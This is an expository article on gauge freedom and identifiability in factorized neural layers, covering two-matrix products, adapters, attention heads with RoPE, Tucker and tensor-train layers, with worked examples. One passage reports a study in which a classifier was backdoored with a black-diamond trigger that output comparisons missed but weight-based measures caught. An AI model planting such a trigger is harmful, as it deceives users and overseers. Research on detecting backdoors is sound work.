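# Identifiability and gauge freedom in tensor-factorized neural layers, and what they imply for reading learned weights

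## Factorized layers and what uniqueness means

A factorized layer of a neural network stores its weights as several smaller arrays, called factors, and applies their product. Engineers use factorized layers to save memory or to reduce the resources needed for later training, and some standard parts of language models are factorized by design. The layer's outputs depend only on the product, and many different sets of factors have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. A researcher who finds a striking pattern in one factor of a trained network may therefore have found either a property of the layer or an accident of how training split the product.

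Identifiability is the extent to which a network's function determines its parameters. Gauge freedom, a term from physics, is the remaining freedom to change the parameters without changing the function. O'Raifeartaigh and Straumann's *Early History of Gauge Theories and Kaluza-Klein Theories* traces the word "gauge" to a 1918 paper by the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who used it in the everyday sense of a change of length or calibration.

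### Arrays and how they multiply

The simplest layer takes a list of n numbers, x, and returns a list of m numbers, y, each a weighted sum of the inputs: yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. The weights form a matrix W with m rows and n columns, so the layer can be written y = Wx. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a block of numbers Tᵢⱼₖ has three. Here the word "tensor" means only a numerical array, as it does in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orús, 2025).

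The outer product of two vectors a and b is the matrix with entries aᵢbⱼ. If a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 4), its rows are (3, 4) and (6, 8), so every row is a multiple of b and every column is a multiple of a. Similarly, the outer product of three vectors a, b and c is the tensor with entries aᵢbⱼcₖ. The rank of a matrix or tensor is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it.

Contracting two arrays means multiplying them along a shared index and summing over it. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case: (BA)ᵢⱼ = Σₛ BᵢₛAₛⱼ, with s running from 1 to r. The index s appears in both factors but not in the result, so it is called an internal index, or a bond index in physics. Each value of s, called a rank coordinate, selects one column of B and the matching row of A. The outer product of that column and row is one term of the sum, so BA is a sum of r outer products and has rank at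 most r.

### Why layers come in factors

Layers are usually factorized to compress them. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while two factors with an internal index of size 16 have 131,072 between them, which is 128 times fewer. Factorization also reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. An engineer can adapt a large model to a new task by freezing W and training only a small correction BA that is added to it, called a low-rank adapter.

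Attention heads are factorized by design. A head is the part of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that lets one position in a text draw on another. For positions with vectors x and z, a standard head uses the score xᵀQKᵀz to determine how much one draws on the other, where Q and K are learned matrices. Q and K usually each have d rows and d/H columns, where d is the number of entries in x and H is the number of heads in the layer (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*). The score depends on Q and K only through QKᵀ, a d by d matrix of rank at most d/H.

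A bilinear layer, which is a kind of multiplicative layer, is also factorized, but its full weight is a three-index tensor T instead of a matrix. The layer computes D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)), where D, L and R are matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) build whole transformers from this layer and write its i-th output as Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ, with Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ DᵢₕLₕⱼRₕₖ. The matrices D, L and R are the factors of T.

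Five forms cover most of the factorized layers in use.

| Form | Formula | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Two-matrix product | Wᵢⱼ = Σₛ BᵢₛAₛⱼ | two matrices |
| CP (canonical polyadic) | Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₛ AᵢₛBⱼₛCₖₛ | one matrix per index, all sharing s |
| Tucker | Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₚₛₜ GₚₛₜUᵢₚVⱼₛZₖₜ | a small core tensor G and one matrix per index |
| Tensor train | Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₚₛ FᵢₚGₚⱼₛHₛₖ | a chain of small tensors |
| Kronecker | W = U ⊗ V | two small matrices; W consists of the blocks UᵢⱼV |

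A bilinear layer is thus a CP decomposition with D, L and R as its factor matrices. A tensor train can also represent an ordinary matrix if we split the row index and the column index into several shorter ones (for example, one index over 4,096 rows becomes two indices of length 64). A tensor train used this way is also called a matrix product operator.

### From factors to function

Two maps lead from the stored numbers to what the layer does. The first multiplies the factors together to give the full weight W, and the second turns W into a function from inputs to outputs. For a linear layer, the second map loses no information, because the layer outputs the first column of W when the input is (1, 0, …, 0), and the other standard basis vectors give the remaining columns. All the ambiguity therefore comes from the first map. For a bilinear layer, the second map also loses information, because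 xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ are the same number.

A gauge transformation changes the factors but leaves the function exactly the same. In a two-matrix product BA, one can replace B with BG⁻¹ and A with GA, where G is any invertible r by r matrix (one whose effect another matrix, G⁻¹, undoes). The new product, BG⁻¹GA, equals BA. These invertible matrices form a group, GL(r), which means that their products and inverses are also in the set. Hamreras and colleagues describe the same transformation for the tensor train, where each internal index can have its own invertible matrix.

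That observation is in tension with another of their claims, that internal indices provide new latent spaces where researchers could study how features develop inside a layer. They acknowledge the difficulty, noting that two versions of the layer that differ by such a move have internal features that differ by a matrix multiplication. The individual coordinates of the new space therefore have no meaning until someone gives a reason to prefer one version.

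The orbit of a set of factors is every set of factors that gauge transformations can turn it into. An invariant is a quantity with the same value everywhere on an orbit. For example, in the scalar layer y = wx, we can store w as the product ba. If w = 6, the orbit is the curve of all pairs (b, a) with ba = 6. The product is an invariant, but b is not because it varies along the curve.

When w = 0, however, the pairs b = 0, a = 5 and b = 0, a = 0 both give the zero function, and no rescaling by a nonzero number turns one into the other. So a group of known transformations need not connect every pair of parameters with the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define identifiability in a way that accounts for this. They call the set of all parameters that give one function the fibre of that function, and they call the parameters identifiable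 up to a group if the group connects any two members of every fibre. By that standard, even ba is not identifiable up to rescaling, but only because of the case w = 0.

### A rotation by 45 degrees

Let W = diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first input and copies the second. We can store W as I times diag(2, 1), where I is the identity matrix. We can also store it as R times Rᵀdiag(2, 1), where R is the rotation by 45 degrees, because the inverse of R is its transpose Rᵀ. The numbers below are rounded to three decimals.

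| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of B | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.707, −0.707), (0.707, 0.707) |
| Rows of A | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (1.414, 0.707), (−1.414, 0.707) |
| Rows of BA | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1) |
| Ax for x = (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2.121, −0.707) |
| Output BAx | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

All eight entries of the factors have changed, but their product is the same matrix, so the output is the same for every input.

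Someone reading the first version would report two separate channels, one from the first input to the first output and one from the second to the second. In the second version, each rank coordinate takes in both inputs and contributes to both outputs, so the same reader would report mixing. The result of an experiment on the factors also depends on the version. If we delete the first rank coordinate and feed in (1, 1), the first version returns (0, 1) and the second returns (0.5, −0.5). Both results are correct, but each describes a particular pair of arrays rather than the layer.

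The rotation left some quantities unchanged. The squares of the entries of A add up to 5 in both versions, but this sum is not an invariant of the layer, because doubling B and halving A is also a gauge transformation and reduces the sum to 1.25. Both transformations leave the rank of W at 2.

### How unique is unique

Some factorized layers have less freedom than this. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose activation function is a power. Its running example has three inputs, two hidden units that square their inputs, and two outputs. The network computes b₁(a₁·x)² + b₂(a₂·x)², where a₁ and a₂ hold the incoming weights of the two hidden units and b₁ and b₂ hold the outgoing weights. Multiplying a₁ by 3 and dividing b₁ by 9 leaves the function unchanged, and so does swapping the two units. If a₁ and a₂ are not multiples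 of each other, and neither are b₁ and b₂, then such rescalings and swaps are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function. A rotation that mixed a₁ with a₂ would change the outputs.

Mathematicians treat representations that differ only in scale, sign or order as equivalent, and grade identifiability by how many inequivalent ones remain. Usevich and colleagues call a network globally identifiable if a generic choice of parameters has no inequivalent alternative, and finitely identifiable if it has at most finitely many. Local identifiability is weaker still, since it excludes alternatives only in some neighbourhood of the given parameters. Finite identifiability is not enough for someone who wants to read a mechanism off the weights, because it still allows inequivalent representations of the same function.

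The two-matrix product does not reach even the local grade of uniqueness when r is 2 or more, because rotating the factors by a tiny angle changes them slightly without changing the product. CP decompositions often reach the top grade.

A "generic" result holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a line in a plane has no area. Usevich and colleagues give weight matrices with collinear rows as an example of the exceptions. A random draw lands in such a set with probability zero, but a training procedure that ties weights together or drives some of them to exactly zero can put a network there, where the generic theorem doesn't apply.

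Interest in these grades comes largely from interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes. Uniqueness makes a statement about a factor into a statement about the function, but no uniqueness theorem determines whether the factor corresponds to anything a person would recognize. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore goes too far in presenting the unique recovery of weights, up to trivial ambiguities, as ensuring the interpretation of hidden representations.

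### Same function, same data, same loss

Gauge freedom concerns different sets of factors that give the same output on every possible input. It is easy to confuse with two looser kinds of agreement, but the matrix diag(2, 1) is enough to show the difference.

Suppose the second entry of the input is zero in every example fed to the layer. Then diag(2, 1) and diag(2, 7) return identical outputs on all the data. They are still different functions, since their outputs differ whenever the second entry is nonzero, so no gauge transformation connects their factors. This ambiguity comes from the data, and more varied data would remove it, whereas no amount of data removes a gauge freedom.

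Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues constructed a case where this matters. They trained an image classifier on photographs of house numbers, then trained it further to add a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it label any digit as a 9 if the image had a small black diamond in the corner. One training image in ten had the diamond. Measures that compare outputs on clean images did not detect the change, but a measure computed from the full weight tensors did.

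Equal loss is an even weaker condition. If a training objective depends only on the length of the output vector, W and RW have the same loss, although for the input (1, 0) W returns (2, 0) and RW returns (1.414, 1.414). Zhao and colleagues give a realistic example from self-supervised learning (training without labels). If the loss depends on the outputs only through inner products between pairs of them, rotating all outputs together changes the function but preserves the loss on every input. They also define symmetries that preserve only an average over the data distribution, so individual outputs may shift as long as the shifts cancel.

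Factors with the same function agree on any data set and have the same loss, but agreeing on a data set or having the same loss does not imply having the same function. Two training runs that end with equal test accuracy and different-looking factors could therefore have the same function, agree only on the data, or have only the same loss. For a linear layer, one can check whether the functions are the same by multiplying out the factors and comparing the full weights. If the products match, the factors differ only by gauge; otherwise, the two runs learned different functions, even if their scores are similar.

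## Products of two matrices: low-rank layers, adapters and attention

Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two factors leaves their product unchanged. When the factors have full rank, exactly one such matrix relates any two pairs with the same product. This result applies to low-rank layers, adapters and the two matrix products inside every attention head, although the position encoding in many current language models removes most of the freedom in one of those two products.

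### The theorem and its proof

Let B be an m × r matrix and A an r × n matrix, both of rank r. If B′ and A′ have the same shapes as B and A, and B′A′ = BA, then B′ = BG and A′ = G⁻¹A for exactly one invertible r × r matrix G.

When B and A have full rank, B has a left inverse L = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, with LB = I, and A has a right inverse N = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, with AN = I.

1. Since L(BA)N = I, the product BA has rank r. A product never has a higher rank than either of its factors, so B′ and A′ have rank r too, and B′ has a left inverse L′ of its own.
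2. Multiply B′A′ = BA on the right by N. This gives B′H = B, where H = A′N is an r by r matrix.
3. Multiply B′A′ = BA on the left by L′. This gives A′ = L′BA, and putting B′H in place of B turns it into A′ = HA.
4. H is invertible, since otherwise B = B′H would have a rank below r. With G = H⁻¹, the equations become B′ = BG and A′ = G⁻¹A.
5. If BG₁ = BG₂, multiplying on the left by L gives G₁ = G₂, so there is only one such G.

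If two training runs end with the same product, Step 2 also lets us compute the G that turns one run's factors into the other's, by inverting H = A′N. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) proves the same theorem for the query and key matrices of an attention head.

### How much freedom r² numbers give

Any invertible G has a singular value decomposition R₁DR₂, where R₁ and R₂ are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and D is diagonal with positive entries. Every gauge transformation of BA therefore rotates the columns of B among themselves, rescales each one, and rotates them again, while applying the inverse to A. Rotations preserve the lengths of B's rows and the angles between them, but rescaling the columns can change both.

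The two rotations take r(r − 1)/2 numbers each and D takes r, so G has r² in all. The factors contain r(m + n) numbers, and subtracting the r² redundant ones leaves r(m + n − r), the dimension of the set of matrices of rank r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, 256 of the 131,072 numbers are redundant, or one in 512.

The 256 numbers in G are a small share of the parameters, but each acts on a whole column of B and a whole row of A. Adding five times the second column of B to the first changes up to 4,096 entries, and subtracting five times the first row of A from the second restores the product. A suitable G can turn the first column of B into any nonzero combination of the 16 original columns. The share of redundant parameters is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a single column can be interpreted, though it is a fair measure of wasted storage.

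### Rank one, and rank below r

With r = 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. G is then a nonzero number c, and the only other factors with the same product are cb and a/c. The function determines the direction of both vectors up to sign, so a researcher can read a rank-one update directly, which is not possible when r is 2 or more.

Factors have more freedom when they lack full rank. Suppose that r = 16 in the example above but the product W has rank 15, and that A also has rank 15. The 16 rows of A then lie in the 15-dimensional row space of W, which leaves 16 × 15 = 240 numbers to choose. The equation BA = W determines how B acts on 15 directions of the internal space, but B can send the remaining direction to any vector with 4,096 entries. This gives 4,336 free dimensions in total, compared with 256 when the factors have full rank. GL(16) also doesn't connect all the solutions,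 because W has other factorizations in which A has rank 16 and B has rank 15, and multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes a rank.

### Low-rank adapters

An adapter starts training in the extreme version of this case. Engineers usually initialize B to zero and A at random, so the adapted model initially computes the same function as the original. While B is zero, A could be any matrix without changing that function.

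The theorem applies once training has brought both factors to full rank. The adapted layer computes (W₀ + BA)x with W₀ frozen, so subtracting W₀ from the layer's weight recovers BA, and the only remaining ambiguity is G. (If W₀ were trainable too, even BA would be ambiguous, because training could move part of it into W₀.) The update is usually written (α/r)BA, where the constant α sets its size. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that this constant does not affect the gauge freedom, since either factor can absorb it.

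Kim also distinguishes two kinds of G. If G only rescales and reorders the rank coordinates, the r outer products that sum to BA stay the same apart from their order. Any other G replaces at least some of them with different outer products that have the same sum. A list of what each rank coordinate of an adapter does therefore describes one of infinitely many such decompositions. G can be chosen independently for each adapted matrix in a model.

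### Two products in every attention head

A head scores a pair of positions with vectors x and z by xᵀQKᵀz, where Q and K have d rows and d_head columns. This score is the inner product of a query vector q = Qᵀx and a key vector k = Kᵀz. The softmax function exponentiates the scores for one position and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the vectors zᵀV, then multiplies the average by an output matrix O with d_head rows and d columns. Since averaging and multiplying by O can happen in either order, V and O affect the output only through their product VO.

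A head thus contains two separate products of two matrices:

- Replacing Q by QG and K by KG⁻ᵀ preserves QKᵀ, where G⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of G.
- Replacing V by VM and O by M⁻¹O preserves VO, where M is another invertible matrix that need not have anything to do with G.

In each attention head, the query-key and value-output symmetries each have d_head² free dimensions, or 16,384 when d_head = 128. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, adds these up over all heads and layers, includes the dimensions from rotating the whole embedding space, and gets a total equal to 1.3% of the parameter count of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

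The redundant share is larger within the attention layers. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, gives the redundant fraction of the attention weights as 1/(2H) when d_head = d/H, where H is the number of heads. This is half the parameters for a single full-width head and a sixteenth for eight heads. Morrow suggests that this may be part of the reason multiple heads work well, in addition to the usual explanation that they attend to different things. However, the fraction only counts dimensions. With eight heads, 15/16 of the parameters are "identified" in this sense, but no individual entry of Q is identified unless the heads have size one, and even then its scale is free.

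### Why some papers find only rotations

Several papers give the query-key symmetry as O(d_head), the rotations and reflections, instead of GL(d_head). François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, do so, but give the full GL(d_head) for values and outputs. They multiply queries and keys by the same matrix S. The score is then qᵀSᵀSk, which equals qᵀk for all q and k only if SᵀS = I. They argue that a more general matrix would need a compensating change in the inner product.

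But the key weights can compensate for a change in the query weights. Take a query q = (1, 2) and a key k = (3, 1), whose dot product gives a score of 5. Doubling the first coordinate of both vectors changes the score to 2 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 14. Doubling it in q and halving it in k keeps the score at 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 5. François and Ravera's list of invariants includes the product of the query and key matrices, which the larger group also preserves. Their restriction to rotations therefore comes from applying the same matrix to queries and keys, not from the layer.

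*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025), which uses the symmetry to merge separately trained models, also considers only rotations. Its claims about rotations hold, but rotations account for slightly less than half of the freedom (8,128 of 16,384 dimensions when d_head = 128). This matters when looking for invariants because rescaling can change the sum of a factor's squared entries, as in the diag(2, 1) example, even though every rotation preserves it.

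### What rotary position embedding leaves

The scores so far ignore word order unless the vectors x and z carry it. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many leading language models use, builds word order into the scores. It groups the d_head coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score depends on the two positions only through their difference. For tokens one position apart the score is xᵀQRKᵀz, where R rotates every pair by one step, and for tokens two positions apart it is xᵀQR²Kᵀz.

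Suppose that replacing Q by QG and Kᵀ by HKᵀ preserves all these scores. If Q and K have full rank, we can cancel them using their one-sided inverses, which leaves GRH = R at distance one and GR²H = R² at distance two. The first equation gives H = R⁻¹G⁻¹R. Substituting this into the second gives GRG⁻¹R = R², so GR = RG. G must therefore commute with the position rotations, and H is again G⁻¹.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same condition from distance zero, where H = G⁻¹ follows immediately. In self-attention, however, a token at distance zero is the token itself, so the score xᵀQKᵀx depends only on the symmetric part of QKᵀ. Using distances one and two avoids this problem.

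In standard RoPE, a matrix G that commutes with R can only rotate and scale each coordinate pair separately. If R rotates a pair by the angle θ, then R + R⁻¹ multiplies both coordinates of that pair by 2cos θ, so R + R⁻¹ is diagonal. G commutes with R and R⁻¹, and therefore with their sum, so G has zeros wherever it would link two coordinates with different diagonal entries in that sum. The angles start at one radian per position and shrink by a constant factor from pair to pair, so their cosines all differ and G cannot mix pairs. Within a pair, the 2 by 2 matrices that commute with a rotation by θ are those with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), which rotate and scale the pair.

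G therefore consists of one scaled rotation per pair, each with two free numbers. This reduces the query-key freedom from d_head² dimensions to d_head, or from 16,384 to 128 when d_head = 128. *Power law graph attention* (2026) notes that the underlying algebra is classical. The result depends on the rotation speeds being different and nonzero. Two pairs rotating at the same speed could mix, giving them eight free numbers in total instead of four, and k coordinates that RoPE left unrotated would keep all of GL(k).

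This makes rotary heads easier to read. Each rotary pair uses two columns of Q and two columns of K, and its contribution to the score is well defined. Saying that a head relies mainly on its slowest pair therefore describes the layer itself, but a claim about one coordinate within a pair still depends on an arbitrary choice of angle.

RoPE does not affect the value-output product, whose gauge freedom keeps all 16,384 dimensions. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that looks for coordinates in which weights lose little when stored with fewer bits, therefore rotates values and outputs but not queries and keys, because there are too few query-key rotations to be useful. Van Nierop estimates 201 million redundant parameters for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model by assuming the full GL(d_head) for queries and keys. But LLaMA uses RoPE, so the query-key part should be about 0.66 million instead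 of 84 million.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the smaller symmetry group that attention with RoPE can represent a strictly larger class of functions than attention without it. The smaller group does imply that the class has more dimensions, but the class does not contain the other one, because a rotary head whose speeds are all nonzero cannot compare the content of two tokens while ignoring the distance between them.

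### Biases, shared keys and normalization

Many implementations add a learned constant vector, a bias, to each query, key and value. The query and key biases must transform along with the weights, b_Q to Gᵀb_Q and b_K to G⁻¹b_K, to keep the scores unchanged. Morrow shows that the key and value biases are redundant. The key bias adds q·b_K to every score for a given query, and softmax cancels anything added equally to all scores. The value bias adds the same vector to the head's output for every input, because the attention weights sum to one, so the layer's output bias can absorb it.

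The argument about the key bias fails for a rotary model that adds the bias before rotating. The extra term then depends on the distance between the tokens, so it differs from key to key and softmax no longer cancels it.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Stacking a group's query matrices vertically turns their products with the shared Kᵀ into a single two-matrix product, so by the theorem the whole group can have only one G. The same holds for the shared value matrix and the group's output matrices, which are placed side by side. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads in eight groups, with d_head = 128. In Morrow's example, sharing alone reduces the redundant query-key dimensions per layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. The model also uses RoPE, and Morrow's formula for sharing and RoPE together gives 1,024.

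| Layer with 64 query heads, d_head = 128 | Free query-key dimensions | Free value-output dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values, no RoPE | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Separate keys and values, RoPE | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
| Eight groups, no RoPE | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Eight groups, RoPE | 1,024 | 131,072 |

Some models rescale every query and key to a fixed length before taking the inner product, which is called query-key normalization. François and Ravera remark in general terms that normalization reduces the symmetry, and the reduction can be derived for this case. The score becomes a constant times the cosine of the angle between q and k. Suppose that changing q to Pq and k to Sk preserves every cosine. Perpendicular vectors must stay perpendicular, so PᵀS is a multiple of the identity. The lengths of Pq and Sk must then be fixed multiples of the lengths of q and k, so P and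 S are the same rotation or reflection, each times a positive number. The remaining freedom is therefore a single matrix from O(d_head), shared by queries and keys, and two scale factors that the normalization cancels. If the model also uses RoPE, the shared matrix is restricted to one rotation angle per coordinate pair.

Implementations often multiply the normalized vectors by a learned gain for each coordinate, which usually removes the rotational freedom too. If the product of the query gain and the key gain has a different size in each coordinate, no rotation that mixes coordinates preserves the scores, so Q and K are unique up to overall scale, signs and order.

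### Are these all the symmetries?

One known transformation is enough to show that a statement about Q depends on the choice of factors. Showing that a statement describes the function is harder, because it requires knowing every transformation that leaves the function unchanged. The theorem on two-matrix products covers every way of factoring a given QKᵀ and VO, but two attention layers with different QKᵀ or VO might still compute the same function.

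Henry and colleagues study how far the function of a single attention head determines the products QKᵀ and VO. They begin with lightning attention, a variant without softmax that uses the scores directly as attention weights. Doubling QKᵀ and halving VO leaves its function unchanged, and for generic parameters such rescaling is the only freedom in the two products, except when both have rank one. In that case, each attended token enters through a product of two numbers, one from the key side and one from the value side, and exchanging the two vectors that produce them leaves the function unchanged. Softmax removes even the rescaling freedom, because doubling the scores changes the attention weights in a way that no constant factor can undo. For sequences of at least two tokens, the function of a softmax head determines QKᵀ and VO exactly, unless its output is always zero.

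For layers with several heads, Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem that assumes all the matrices have rank d_head and no two heads have the same QKᵀ. Under these assumptions, two layers compute the same function only if they have the same number of heads and differ by reordering the heads and applying the two invertible matrices in each. The second assumption is necessary because heads with equal QKᵀ assign equal attention weights, so only the sum of their VO matrices affects the output. Both assumptions hold for generic weights. The theorem still holds when a fixed position vector is added to each input, as in the original transformer. For RoPE, Tran and colleagues prove that the only symmetries are the scaled rotations of coordinate pairs, the invertible value-output matrices and the reordering of heads.

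Much less is certain about several layers in sequence. For generic stacks of lightning layers with one head each and no skip connections (the paths that add a layer's input to its output), Henry and colleagues find one more kind of freedom, in which an invertible matrix transforms the output of one layer and the next layer undoes it. They conjecture that softmax removes only the rescalings from this list. To test the conjecture, they numerically computed the dimension of the set of functions for two-layer networks of widths 3 to 10, and it matched the prediction every time. This is evidence against further continuous freedom, but a dimension count would not reveal a separate set of weights with the same function.

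Real transformers have skip connections and several heads per layer, which Henry and colleagues leave to future work. Skip connections should reduce the freedom between layers because they add vectors from different layers, which must therefore share a coordinate system. In van Nierop's analysis, the remaining freedom is a single rotation shared by the whole stack, which must also be applied to the token embeddings. He does not claim that his list of symmetries is complete.

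## Tucker, tensor-train and Kronecker layers

In a layer with more than two factors, each internal index that joins two tensors has the same freedom as a two-matrix product. This leaves three invertible matrices free in a three-way Tucker layer and one per internal index in a tensor train. A Kronecker product of two matrices has no internal index, and only a single scale factor is free.

### Inserting a matrix on one index

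Suppose an internal index s joins two tensors, P and Q, in a larger network. If we group all other indices of P into one label i and all other indices of Q into one label j, the sum over s is a product of two matrices. Replacing P with PX and Q with X⁻¹Q leaves this product unchanged for any invertible X. Since X acts only on s, no other tensor has to change. *Bounding Classical and Quantum Correlations in Bayesian Networks with Quasiprobabilities* (2026) proves this for networks of any shape.

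*A Practical Guide to the Numerical Implementation of Tensor Networks I* (2022) concludes from this argument that tensor decompositions are never unique. That is strictly true, but the freedom ranges from one parameter to many thousands. The argument applies only to an index that joins exactly two tensors, so it doesn't cover CP layers, where three matrices share one index.

### Tucker layers

A Tucker layer has the full weight Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₚₛₜ GₚₛₜUᵢₚVⱼₛZₖₜ. The internal indices p, s and t have sizes R₁, R₂ and R₃, and connect the core G to U, V and Z respectively. Multiplying U, V and Z on the right by any invertible matrices leaves T unchanged if the core absorbs the inverses, so the gauge freedom is at least GL(R₁) × GL(R₂) × GL(R₃).

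*A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (Jacobsson, 2025) shows that there is no further freedom if R₁, R₂ and R₃ are as small as T allows. Flattening T into a matrix with rows indexed by i and columns by the pair (j, k) gives U times a matrix formed from the core, V and Z. By the two-matrix theorem, any other valid choice of U is therefore UX for some invertible X. The same holds for V and Z. Once all three matrices are chosen, applying their left inverses to T recovers the core.

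The layer stores R₁R₂R₃ + n₁R₁ + n₂R₂ + n₃R₃ numbers, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the sizes of the outer indices. Of these numbers, R₁² + R₂² + R₃² are redundant. For a 64 × 64 × 64 tensor with internal indices of size 8, 192 of the 2,048 stored numbers are redundant.

The columns of U and of UX span the same subspace, and the full weight determines that subspace. If i indexes the layer's outputs, a researcher can correctly report that the layer writes only to a particular 8-dimensional subspace of the 64 output dimensions. The direction of a single column within that subspace is still arbitrary, as in a two-matrix product.

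The core entry Gₚₛₜ depends on the choice of columns in U, V and Z, so it can't be read on its own as the strength of the interaction between column p of U, column s of V and column t of Z. Suppose a 2 × 2 × 2 core has G₁₁₁ = G₂₂₂ = 1 and all other entries 0, which looks like two separate interactions of equal strength. If we multiply the first column of U by 10 and keep the weight tensor fixed, G₁₁₁ falls to 0.1 while G₂₂₂ stays at 1, so the relative strength is arbitrary. If we instead replace the columns u₁ and u₂ of U with u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, the same tensor has a core with four nonzero entries, where G₁₁₁, G₁₂₂ and G₂₁₁ are ½ and G₂₂₂ is −½, so the apparent number of interactions and their signs also depend on the choice of columns.

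Tarasov and colleagues therefore say that Tucker factors and core values are not directly interpretable. They add that requiring orthonormal columns reduces the freedom but does not generally remove it, because rotations remain. If a researcher fixes the columns of U, V and Z for an independent reason, for example because each is a known feature, the core entries become well-defined coefficients.

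The core as a whole does contain information about the layer. In the 64 × 64 × 64 example, the core has 512 entries and the gauge group has 192 dimensions, two of which only move scale between U, V and Z and leave the core unchanged. At most 190 dimensions of the core are therefore arbitrary, and at least 322 are not. The exception is a core with R₁ = R₂R₃. Jacobsson's construction for this case amounts to turning the flattened core into an identity matrix, so that U, V and Z contain all the information about the layer.

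### Tensor trains

In a tensor train, each factor shares an internal index with the next one, so the gauge freedom includes one GL(rₖ) for each link of size rₖ. Jacobsson shows that there is no other freedom when the links have the smallest sizes that can represent the full weight. The proof cuts the chain at the first link, applies the two-matrix theorem to the two pieces, and repeats this along the rest of the chain.

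For example, we can split the row index and the column index of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix into three indices of size 16 each and store the matrix as three factors with links of size 16. The two end factors have 4,096 entries each and the middle one has 65,536, for a total of 73,728. The links account for 2 × 16² = 512 redundant numbers.

A smaller example, which we can work by hand, is the matrix W with rows (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which maps four inputs to two outputs. If we number the outputs i = 0, 1 and label the inputs jk = 00, 01, 10, 11, the entry of W is 1 when i + j + k is even and 0 when it is odd. We can write W as a tensor train with first factor F, last factor H, and a middle factor made up of one 2 × 2 matrix Gⱼ for each value of j. The entry for i, j and k is row i of F times Gⱼ times column k of H. The table gives the rows of each matrix before and after inserting the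 matrix X with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| | Original factors | X on the first link | X on both links |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) |
| G₀ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (½, ½), (½, −½) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| G₁ | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (½, ½), (−½, ½) | (1, 0), (0, −1) |
| H | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (½, ½), (½, −½) |

The first insertion does not change H, and the second does not change F. We can check this factorization at the entry i = 1, j = 1, k = 0, where W is 1. With X on both links, multiplying row (1, −1) of F by G₁ gives (1, 1), and multiplying that by the first column of H gives ½ + ½ = 1.

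The factors store 16 numbers, and each link makes four of them redundant. That leaves eight, which is the number of entries in W.

Someone reading the original factors would describe a two-state machine whose internal index starts at i, flips when j = 1, and must finally match k. With X on both links, the two internal coordinates never mix, and the layer is the sum of a constant ½ and a term of ½ that changes sign once for each index equal to 1. Both descriptions are exact, but the layer keeps track of a state only in the first.

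Tarasov and colleagues explain that the values of a tensor train's internal indices can be described as states when the train represents a probability distribution and its factors are non-negative and suitably normalized. The train is then a hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences in which each value of an internal index is a hidden state. A tensor train that represents an ordinary weight matrix doesn't have these constraints, so the values of its internal indices don't correspond to states of a hidden process.

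### Closing the chain into a ring

A tensor ring joins the last factor of the chain to the first with one more internal index. The new index brings another invertible matrix, but the number of redundant dimensions grows by one less than the number of entries in that matrix. This is because inserting the same multiple of the identity, cI, on every link multiplies each factor by c on one side and divides it by c on the other, which leaves every factor unchanged. In an open train, the same insertions rescale the two end factors. Gao, Peng and Yuan (2026) therefore count r₁² + … + r_d² − 1 redundant dimensions for a ring of d factors in *Quotient geometry of tensor ring decomposition*.

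The proof that no other freedom exists relies on a theorem from physics that requires at least three factors in the ring. Each outer index must also be at least as large as the product of the two internal indices next to it, and each factor must have full rank when flattened into a matrix with the outer index on one side and the two internal indices on the other. In a ring of two factors, both internal indices join the same pair of tensors, so an invertible matrix can mix them as if they were one index. If both have size 4, the freedom has 256 dimensions, compared with 31 when each index is mixed separately.

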